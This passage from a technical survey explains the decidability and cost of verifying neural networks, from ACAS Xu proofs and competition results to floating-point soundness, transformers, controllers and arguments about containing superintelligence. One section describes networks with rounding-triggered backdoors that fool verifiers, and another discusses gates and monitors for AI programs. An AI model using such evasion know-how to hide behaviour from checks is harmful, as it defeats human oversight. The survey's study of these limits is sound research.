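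The engineers who designed the system also specified properties that the networks should have. In plain words, Property 3 is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). The formal version replaces "directly ahead" and "moving towards" with an interval for each input, so the situations it covers form a five-dimensional box.

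Many networks have no specification this clear. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. People usually verify a narrower property of image classifiers called robustness, which means that small changes to a given image don't change its label.

### From a network to a statement about real numbers

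A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum z. In a ReLU network this function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the neuron is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

The equation v = ReLU(z) means the same as "either z > 0 and v = z, or z ≤ 0 and v = 0". Property 3 therefore fails for a network exactly when there are real numbers for the inputs, neurons and outputs such that the inputs lie in the box, every neuron's equation holds, and "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Written out, this condition has one clause for each of the 300 neurons, but it uses only addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers.

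Alfred Tarski proved that the theory of the real numbers with these operations is complete and decidable. Its axioms are the usual rules for adding, multiplying and ordering numbers, together with the principles that every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a zero. Tarski's procedure removes the phrases "there is a number" and "for every number" from a statement one at a time. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0, which no longer mentions x. When no such phrase is left, the statement only compares particular numbers, and a calculation settles it. As Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, note, ReLU is definable in this theory, so the procedure applies to every ReLU network. (Some other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, involve exponentials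 and fall outside it.)

### Why Gödel's theorem does not apply

This theory can be complete because it does not contain all of ordinary arithmetic, even though it has addition and multiplication and the real numbers include the whole numbers. It meets the other conditions of Gödel's first theorem, since it is consistent and an algorithm can recognise its axioms.

In the language of real arithmetic, a formula can define 0, 1, 2 or any other particular whole number, but no formula is true of all the whole numbers and nothing else. This follows from Tarski's procedure, which turns any formula about a single unknown x into a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities in x. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere changes sign only finitely often, so the numbers that satisfy the formula make up finitely many intervals and isolated points. The whole numbers are infinitely many isolated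 points.

Without such a formula, the theory cannot express "for every whole number n, program p has not halted after n steps", so the constructions behind Gödel's theorem do not work in it. Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much harder a question can be over the whole numbers than over the real numbers. Mathematicians took over three centuries to prove that x³ + y³ = z³ and similar equations with higher powers have no solutions in positive whole numbers. Over the positive real numbers, an obvious solution to x³ + y³ = z³ is x = 1, y = 1 and z = the cube root of 2.

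One pass through a network takes a fixed number of steps, so questions about it don't require reasoning about all the whole numbers. The valve controller in the previous section ran a loop with no limit on the number of steps, but an ACAS Xu network stops after computing its six layers.

### A proof by cases

Tarski's own procedure is far too slow to run on a network. Verifiers for ReLU networks instead use the fact that once we fix which neurons are active, only linear equations and inequalities remain.

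Take a network with one input x, two neurons, and the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). The property to prove is that the output is at most 1 for every x from −1 to 3. The first neuron is active when x > 0, and the second when x > 1, which gives four cases:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Values of x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | above 0, up to 1 | x |
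| active | active | above 1, up to 3 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| inactive | active | none | none |

A verifier looks for a violation by adding "output > 1" to each case. The first case then requires 0 > 1, the second requires an x that is both at most 1 and greater than 1, and the third requires 1 > 1. The fourth case contains no values of x. So the property holds for all infinitely many inputs. If the property were that the output is at most 0.9, the second case would give a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

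Most tools try to avoid listing the cases by first computing rough bounds, which here put ReLU(x) between 0 and 3 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 2. These bounds show that the output is at most 3, which is too weak to prove the property. So the tool splits the problem, say at x = 1. On the left, the first neuron outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0, which proves the property for that half. On the right, both neurons are active, and a tool that tracks formulas as well as numbers can compute the output as x − (x − 1) = 1. This method, called branch and bound, is complete for ReLU networks because enough splitting always leads to linear cases.

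### The number of cases

Each additional neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons. Most of them are impossible, like the fourth case above, and good bounds eliminate many others at once. But no known method avoids exponential growth for every network.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) studied whether some input in a given region leads to an output in a given region. This question is in NP, meaning that every "yes" has a short certificate. Here the certificate is a list of the active neurons, which leaves a linear problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The question is also NP-hard, so an efficient method for all ReLU networks would give efficient methods for every problem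 in NP, including many that people have tried to solve efficiently for decades without success.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of the type called 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a given formula. Each input of the network stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the neurons compute "and", "or" and "not". Since the inputs are real numbers, the network also has to rule out values such as 0.5. Two neurons per variable are enough for this, because

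ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = 0

exactly when x is 0 or 1. A ReLU network can therefore pick out two whole numbers, and a larger one can pick out a longer finite list. Picking out all of them, as Gödel's theorem would require, would take infinitely many neurons. In this setting the whole numbers make verification expensive without making it undecidable.

Sälzer and Lange proved that deciding whether a network can violate a property is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. Every violation has a short certificate. Every true property has a proof, but most complexity theorists expect the shortest proof to be exponentially long for some networks.

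### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the ACAS Xu questions as a test for verifiers in 2017, together with a tool called Reluplex. Reluplex ext"ends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, so that it splits a neuron into cases only when necessary. They also claimed that verification is NP-complete, though Sälzer and Lange later repaired the proof. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

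The benchmark now consists of 186 questions. It tests the first four properties on all 45 networks and six more properties on one network each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved that the network satisfies the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

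The 2026 competition covered networks ranging from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, though. Some of the questions about the largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, allow a change to only one pixel.

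A benchmark of harder questions gives a better idea of how much computing time verification can take. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers by a method meant to make their robustness provable, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 questions about each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, including 658 for one network and 1,433 for a wider version of the same network. Enough computing time would answer each of these questions, so none of the timeouts involves independence.

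NP-hardness also doesn't make every instance hard. One competition benchmark consists of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles, and in 2025 three tools solved all 100. SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of attempting a proof, received penalties on 33.

Some answers in the competition are wrong. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues count 1 incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, whose developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions and has no listed errors, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A tool with no listed errors may still have made some, because nobody knows the right answer to most questions in advance. The organisers catch a false claim that a property holds only if another tool finds a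 valid counterexample. Two benchmarks address this problem. The 3-SAT networks have known answers, and another set contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods.

### Certificates for verifiers' answers

When a verifier reports a violation, anyone can check it without trusting the verifier, by running the network on the input the verifier found. A claim that a property holds needs a different kind of certificate.

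One form of certificate is the tree of case splits with a short calculation for each case. By Farkas's lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them to get an obvious falsehood. In the second case of the example, a violation would require both x ≤ 1 and 1 < x. Adding these gives x + 1 < x + 1, so no violation exists. The verifier may need a long search to find the right multipliers, but a separate checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the splits leave out no case. The checker can use exact fractions, and if the certificate passes, rounding errors or bugs in the verifier don't matter. As with the kernel of a proof assistant, one then only has to trust a much smaller program. The certificate still grows with the number of cases, so the work can still grow exponentially.

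Several groups have published methods for producing such proofs. The competition does not yet require them, but Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal. For now, most claims in the competition that a property holds depend on the verifier's own code being correct.

### The network that runs on the computer

Even a perfect certificate of this kind applies to a network that computes with real numbers. But computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of each operation. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits.

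Over the real numbers, the two-neuron network's output is at most 1 for every x, not just for x between −1 and 3. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, this bound fails at x = 16,777,218. The format cannot represent x − 1 = 16,777,217, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216, and the output is 2. Between −1 and 3, rounding never pushes the output above 1, so the original property still holds.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

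An ACAS Xu network's properties are still decidable when it runs in floating-point arithmetic. Its five 32-bit inputs have at most 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, so in principle someone could test them all. That would take about 10⁴⁸ runs, so the obstacle is again the amount of computation rather than Gödel's theorem.

A more practical approach is to treat the network as an ordinary program and give its code to a software verifier that models rounding exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 examples written in C, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the right answers from how they had built the examples or from exhaustive testing. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the examples and a wrong one on 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer, and giving them explicit code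 for functions such as tanh made little difference. They are therefore much weaker than the tools that scale to large networks by assuming real numbers.

Rounding also depends on the order of operations. In the 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and some vary the order from one run to the next. The file format that verifiers read doesn't specify the order. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without a formula.

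The organisers of VNN-COMP ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the same answers twice, first with no tolerance for rounding and then with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox and from 0 to 19 for another tool, NNV. In 2026 the organisers fixed one reference environment and stopped counting borderline counterexamples against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because no rule of this kind can make such cases independent of the implementation.

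### Networks built to exploit rounding

Someone who knows how a network will run can exploit these differences deliberately. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its claims are true of the real-number network, and practically sound if they are true of the network as deployed. They proved that the usual methods of computing bounds can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

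To demonstrate this, they built networks from a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy, adding a "detector" neuron whose output depends on how the machine does arithmetic. One detector adds up 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. Added from left to right, these give 512, the exact answer. If 2⁵³ comes first, every 1 is lost to rounding and the sum is 0. A zero activates a backdoor that makes the classifier give wrong labels. A verifier that adds from left to right finds that the detector always outputs 512 and concludes that the backdoor is never activated, which is correct for the real-number network.

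The researchers ran three networks with order-sensitive detectors in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They also tested ten verifier configurations on each network, and on another whose detector responds to the number format:

| Detector | Environments that opened the backdoor | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
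| Number format | opens in the chosen format | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 (the 512 ones) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

An open backdoor reduced accuracy to 0.11%. With the first order detector, one GPU setup had 0.11% accuracy on images processed one at a time and 98.11% on batches of ten. The third detector, which was the hardest for verifiers, never opened its backdoor in the environments tested, so the danger remains theoretical for that design.

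These are attacks by someone who controls the weights, and they do not show that rounding would break a proof about ACAS Xu. In a network without such extreme weights, rounding usually changes the scores very little. One remedy is to prove a stronger property over the real numbers, such as that the score for "clear of conflict" is always above the lowest score by some margin, and then prove that rounding errors are smaller than that margin. Standard error bounds for sums hold for every order of addition. For the detector with 512 ones, the bound is about 1,000, which is large enough to show that the output might be 0. But bounds this cautious will leave more questions undecided, and they do not cover software that replaces the sums with a different algorithm.

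Szász and colleagues suggest making strong assumptions about the deployment environment instead. If the order of operations, the number format and the rounding rules are fixed, a verifier that follows them exactly is practically sound. Its proof covers only that setup, so moving the network to another GPU, or changing the batch size in a way that affects the order of addition, requires a new proof.

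## Networks with exponentials, attention or feedback

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, uses only ReLU neurons and computes its answer in one pass. Many other networks lack at least one of these features. Sigmoid networks compute exponentials, transformers and graph networks accept inputs of any size, and a controller runs repeatedly, with each output affecting its next input. Some of these differences make verification undecidable, at least for idealised networks with exact numbers and no limit on size or running time. Nobody knows whether verification is decidable for sigmoid networks.

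### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's exponential function problem

The sigmoid function σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the similar function tanh rises from −1 to 1. Both use exponentials, which Tarski's procedure does not handle. Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers stays decidable if one adds the exponential function, a question logicians call Tarski's exponential function problem.

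Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable. If it is, verification of sigmoid networks is decidable too. Isac and colleagues replace each equation y = σ(x) with (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, which turns a question about the network into one about real arithmetic with exponentiation. They also proved a converse for networks that may combine sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and a less common function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). An algorithm that could verify all such networks would settle Tarski's problem.

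The converse is harder because a network multiplies its values only by fixed weights, never by each other. The proof recovers general multiplication from the activation functions. A verification question can ask for a number a with σ(a) = x, which amounts to running the sigmoid backwards. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

because σ⁻¹(x) is ln x − ln(1 − x), 2 tanh⁻¹(x) is ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x), and NLReLU(x) is ln(1 + x). Once logarithms are available, ln a + ln b = ln(ab) gives multiplication. The logicians Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had already shown that an algorithm for addition, multiplication and one particular bounded exponential function would be enough to settle Tarski's problem, and Isac and colleagues express that function in the same way.

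The proof needs NLReLU, which few engineers use, so networks with only sigmoid and tanh neurons might be decidable even if Tarski's extended theory is not. Such networks are known to be decidable when they have a single hidden layer.

### Exact ties

Gödel's theorem would require a formula that picks out the whole numbers. Even with exponentials, no formula does this, because Wilkie proved that the solutions of any formula about one unknown real number form finitely many intervals and isolated points. Adding the sine function would make such a formula possible, since sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is a whole number, and the theory with exponentials, sine and π is undecidable.

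With exponentials alone, the difficulty is recognising exact equality. A computer that calculates more and more digits of a nonzero expression will eventually find a nonzero digit, but a long row of zeros does not prove that an expression equals zero.

Schanuel's conjecture, from number theory, would rule out unexpected coincidences between numbers and their exponentials. Suppose n real numbers are linearly independent, meaning that no sum of rational multiples of them is zero unless all the multiples are. According to the real form of the conjecture, these numbers and their exponentials include at least n that no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects. For example, 1 and ln 2 are linearly independent, and their exponentials are e and 2. Since 1 and 2 are rational, the conjecture implies that no such equation connects e and ln 2.

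Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that if Schanuel's conjecture holds, Tarski's theory of the real numbers remains decidable when extended with the exponential function. They also showed that the extended theory's decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, gave a new proof of the first result with an explicit list of axioms. The axioms are those of an ordered field, together with the requirements that e⁰ = 1, that the exponential function is its own derivative, and that every non-empty set that can be defined by a formula and has an upper bound has a least upper bound. If Schanuel's conjecture holds, this theory is complete and therefore decidable.

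Schanuel's conjecture and the decidability of Tarski's extended theory were both still open in autumn 2026. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) states the theory's decidability as a conjecture, and Kojelis and Lutz (2026), in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, call Schanuel's conjecture "a famous unsolved problem". If Tarski's extended theory is undecidable, so is verification for the networks with all four activation functions, and every sound theory, including ZFC if it is sound, leaves some property of such a network unproved.

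Even if the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation were undecidable, it would usually still be possible to determine whether a network's output is at most c for all inputs in a closed box. Sufficiently precise numerical bounds will prove the property if the true maximum is below c, and a search will find an input that violates it if the maximum is above c. Both methods can fail only when the maximum equals c. For example, a single sigmoid neuron with inputs from −1 to 0 has a maximum output of exactly ½. Numerical bounds would easily prove that the output is at most 0.501, but they would never prove on their own that it is at most ½, which can be shown with a line of algebra.

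The verification problem is decidable if an error tolerance is allowed. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that computing a network's largest output to within ε is NP-complete for sigmoid as well as ReLU neurons, and they show how to convert any specification made of linear inequalities into this problem. The tolerance occasionally causes a false alarm when the output comes within ε of the limit without crossing it.

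### Transformers that read texts of any length

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process a sequence of symbols using attention, which lets the calculation at one position use values from others. An encoder is a transformer that reads a whole text and computes an output such as "spam" or "not spam". In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether an algorithm can determine if a given encoder accepts at least one text.

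This question is simpler than most verification tasks, so a proof that it is undecidable also applies to them. For example, proving that an encoder accepts only texts in which a value follows every key means showing that it accepts no text with a missing value, which is again a question about whether a certain kind of text exists.

Sälzer and colleagues proved that the problem is undecidable for an idealised encoder that reads texts of any length and calculates exactly. The encoder uses hard attention, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score and splits it equally if positions tie. Their proof uses a puzzle in which a player arranges tiles of finitely many types in rows of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, following rules about which types may lie side by side and which may lie above one another. Such puzzles can imitate a Turing machine. Each row records the tape after one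 step, and the rules allow only correct steps, so the player can finish the puzzle if and only if the machine halts.

A text can list the tiles row by row, and the encoder checks whether they follow the rules. Each symbol comes with its position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. The encoder can use these sums (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on) to work out where the rows begin and end. Attention can then fetch the neighbouring tiles, and small ReLU networks compare them. The encoder accepts a text if and only if the text describes a finished puzzle, so an algorithm that could tell whether the encoder accepts any text at all would also solve the halting problem.

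The same construction turns M, the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, into a specific encoder. If ZFC is consistent, this encoder rejects every text, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. The encoder is as artificial as the valve controller, since its weights contain M's search program.

Limiting the encoder's precision makes the problem decidable if the number of bits is fixed. A b-bit number can take only 2ᵇ values, so the encoder's position codes must eventually repeat. The problem remains undecidable if the number of bits grows in proportion to log n for a text of length n, which is enough to write down a position.

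The decision can still take an extremely long time. Sälzer and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard for fixed-width encoders with arbitrary position codes. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that certificates may be exponentially long and checking them may take exponential time. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithms, which nobody has proved for NP-hard problems in general.

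Limiting the text to n symbols also makes the problem decidable. The problem is NP-complete if n is written in unary, so that the input grows in proportion to n, and NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in binary or decimal. The second result looks worse mainly because complexity is measured relative to the length of the input, and a limit of a million symbols takes only seven digits to write.

### Graph networks and multiplication

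A graph neural network takes a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and computes a list of numbers for each node. In each layer, a node's new numbers depend on its old ones and on the sum of its neighbours' numbers. Some designs also add up the numbers of all nodes in the graph. Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, studied questions such as whether any graph, however large, contains a node that a given network accepts.

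The answer depends on the activation function. Truncated ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the weights are fractions and the nodes start with values of 0 or 1, each layer can produce only finitely many values. The neighbours affect a node only through how many of them have each value, so a formula can describe the layer with conditions such as "three times the number of red neighbours minus twice the number of blue ones is at least 5".

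These conditions can be expressed in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, which is complete and decidable. Benedikt and colleagues combined it with a simple logic of graphs and proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the network sums only over neighbours. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time.

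Ordinary ReLU has no upper limit, so a node's value can grow with the graph. If a node has n neighbours, and each has m neighbours with value 1, two rounds of addition give the node the value n × m. The network can therefore multiply whole numbers of any size, and Presburger arithmetic no longer describes it. Benedikt and colleagues proved that some questions decidable for truncated ReLU become undecidable for ordinary ReLU, while others remain decidable.

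Limiting how many neighbours a node may have also restores decidability, as Sälzer and Lange showed in 2023 for a different type of specification. If every node has at most d neighbours, a network with L layers that sums only over neighbours computes each node's output from at most 1 + d + d² + … + dᴸ nodes. Only finitely many neighbourhoods can occur, whatever the size of the graph.

### A ReLU controller in a feedback loop

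A controller's output changes the state of a machine, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. Engineers usually want such a loop to be stable. A loop is globally asymptotically stable if the state approaches 0 from every starting point and stays as close to 0 as one likes when it starts close enough. Korda (2022) proved in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* that no algorithm can decide whether a loop has this property, even when the system is linear and the controller is a ReLU network.

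Korda's proof is short because it builds on an earlier theorem about saturated linear systems. In these, each step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and then cuts off every number below −1 or above 1. No algorithm can tell which of these systems are stable. ReLU neurons can do the cutting off, since

sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

equals x between −1 and 1, and stays at −1 or 1 outside that range. Every saturated linear system is therefore also a ReLU network in a loop, and an algorithm for the networks would decide stability for saturated systems too.

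Saturated systems are hard to analyse because they can compute. A single exact number can store a counter of any size, for instance by using 2⁻ⁿ to represent n. Halving the number adds 1 to the counter, doubling it subtracts 1, and the cut-off lets the system behave differently in different cases. Two counters and a finite list of instructions are enough to imitate any program. With exact numbers and unlimited time, a loop whose controller has a few dozen neurons may behave like a general-purpose computer.

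Individual loops can still be proved stable. The usual certificate is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state x a number V(x) ≥ 0 that falls by at least |x|² at every step. The total fall cannot exceed the starting value of V, so the sum of all the |x|² is finite and x must approach 0. Suppose the state is one number and the next state is ½ ReLU(x). Then V(x) = (4/3)x² works, because a positive x drops to x/2 and V falls by exactly x², while a negative x goes to 0 and V falls by (4/3)x².

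Korda finds such functions by semidefinite programming, an efficient optimisation method that can search for suitable polynomials of a given degree. The examples include systems with up to 50 state variables and networks with several hundred neurons. If the search fails, the engineer can try a higher degree, but because the problem is undecidable, no formula can give a sufficient degree in advance. Some stable loops may have no certificate of this kind.

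### Finite networks and the cost of checking them

In each undecidable case, something has no limit: the length of the text, the size of the values in the graph, or the precision and running time of the loop. A real computer limits all of these, so the questions become decidable in principle. Questions about sigmoid networks are also decidable there, since a sigmoid on b-bit numbers is a finite table.

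Verification is still hard with finite arithmetic. Many developers quantise their networks, which means storing and processing numbers with few bits. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that verifying a ReLU network with a fixed number format is NP-complete, just as it is with exact fractions. Discrete values often make problems harder. For example, systems of linear inequalities are easy to solve over the real numbers but NP-complete over the whole numbers.

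In 2021 Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved a PSPACE-hardness result for verifying quantised networks, which many people took to show that quantisation makes verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the specifications, which could refer to individual bits instead of only stating linear inequalities.

The specification also determines the cost for networks with exact numbers. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classified several properties of ReLU networks that matter for security and fairness:

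| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is the output independent of the secret inputs? | co-NP-complete |
| Does the output never fall when a given input rises? | co-NP-complete |
| Does the classification stay the same if only a protected attribute changes? | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a patch that forces a chosen label on every image? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can small errors in the stored weights cause a forbidden output? | ∃ℝ-complete |

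The first three questions are as hard as ordinary ReLU verification, and inputs that break the property are a short certificate for a "no" answer. Finding a backdoor patch is probably harder, because even someone who has the right patch must prove that it works on every image. Wurm's result assumes that the patch uses a finite set of pixel values. If the weights may contain errors and the inputs are also unknown, the equations multiply unknowns together, and the question becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Tarski's procedure decides all five questions, so none of them has an independent instance.

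An NP-complete problem need not take exponential time. Many theorists have assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some c greater than 1. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. A refutation does not give a polynomial-time algorithm, but it removes one reason for expecting the worst verification problems to need fully exponential time.

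### Whether a bounded proof is enough

A proof that holds only within certain limits is enough if the deployed system has the same limits. If a spam filter cuts off every message after 500 symbols, a proof for all texts of up to 500 symbols covers everything the filter will process. A proof for texts of up to 20 symbols would be much easier to find, but it wouldn't cover most messages.

For sigmoid networks, checking a property to within an error tolerance may be better than checking it exactly. Rounding can break a property that holds with no margin, so an engineer has good reason to treat that case as a failure.

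Stability is less straightforward because rounding can change the answer. Suppose a controller multiplies an error by 0.9 at each step. The error approaches 0 over the real numbers. But if the computer rounds to the nearest whole unit, an error of 4 becomes 3.6, which rounds back to 4, so it never shrinks. The real-number proof is correct but does not apply to this machine. The user probably needs a proof that the error ends up within some acceptable range and stays there.

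Limiting the running time can also make a proof require more computation. To check a 300-neuron controller over 60 steps, a verifier can combine 60 copies of the network into one with 18,000 neurons. If the machine it controls is linear, the check is decidable, but the number of possible cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. A Lyapunov function covers every step, and checking it requires reasoning about only one. So for a controller that runs for years, an engineer would do better to look first for a guarantee with no time limit, even though no method is certain to find one.

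Neither approach currently helps much with language models. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols and a limit of 500 positions has more than 10²³⁰⁰ possible inputs. Sälzer and colleagues note that the existing methods for verifying transformers are all incomplete, so they can leave even decidable questions unresolved.

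## Checkers asked to judge every program

A verifier for ACAS Xu examines one network at a time, and its users can choose a network that is easy to verify. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) instead considered a checker that must judge any program. They argued that nobody can contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people.

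### The halting problem and harm

In their model, a superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D that describes the state of the world. Containing the machine requires two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) blocks the run if it would harm people and allows it otherwise.

To prove that no algorithm computes Harm, Alfonseca and colleagues take any program T with an input I and build this program:

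```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() stands for some procedure that harms people and finishes in finite time. T runs in isolation and harms nobody, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I. Anyone who could compute Harm could therefore solve the halting problem. The result is a special case of Rice's theorem.

Applying this theorem to superintelligence requires another assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate every program and that its language contains HarmHumans(). They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem.

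This is true of a single method meant to work for every such machine, but it doesn't show that any particular machine is beyond verification. A machine could simulate any program it is given and keep the valve from the earlier example shut whatever the result. Its language may well include an instruction to open the valve, but a short proof shows that the machine never opens it. The theorem is more relevant to a machine that gives every program it receives control of the valve, because no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether that machine will open it.

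Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment to the Busy Beaver problem. When they wrote, experts believed that about 40 five-state machines would run forever, but nobody had proved it. The proof of BB(5) has since settled whether each of them halts, although no algorithm can do this for machines of every size.

### Gates that refuse some harmless programs

Control requires allowing every harmless program as well as blocking every harmful one. Containment would be easy if it only required blocking harmful programs, since a gate could block everything. A more useful gate would run only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case we must accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but a gate's errors can all be refusals of harmless programs.

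Some refusals of this kind are unavoidable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which studies gates for AI agents, proves that a rulebook of n bits cannot approve every compliant plan of n bits. A longer rulebook can approve more plans, but it will always leave out some compliant ones.

A gate can also watch a program while it runs. For HaltHarm, a monitor could run T one step at a time and stop the program when the next instruction is HarmHumans(), without having to predict whether T halts. According to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only policies whose violations an algorithm can recognise. "Never" statements meet this condition if somebody has defined the forbidden action exactly. Writing that definition may be the hardest part, because real harm rarely comes as one labelled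 instruction.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the proof but points out that engineers study particular programs. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, it notes, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

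Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty cannot work under such restrictions. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people carry out the ones they have a reason to carry out.

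CSER's reply is right about what the theorem implies, but it may be too optimistic about practice. CSER says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. But nobody designed the six-state machine Antihydra to be unpredictable, and nobody yet knows whether it halts. Some AI agents also write and run their own code, and banning arbitrary subroutines would make them much less useful. Engineers can still try to prove that such code cannot access certain files or devices, whatever it computes. CSER itself warns that complex AI systems may have unintended consequences that are very hard to predict in practice.

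### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building guarantees into an AI system's architecture instead of verifying the system afterwards. They assume that a judge already exists, a program that reads the AI's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI system will satisfy the judge on every input, so they look for systems that designers can verify.

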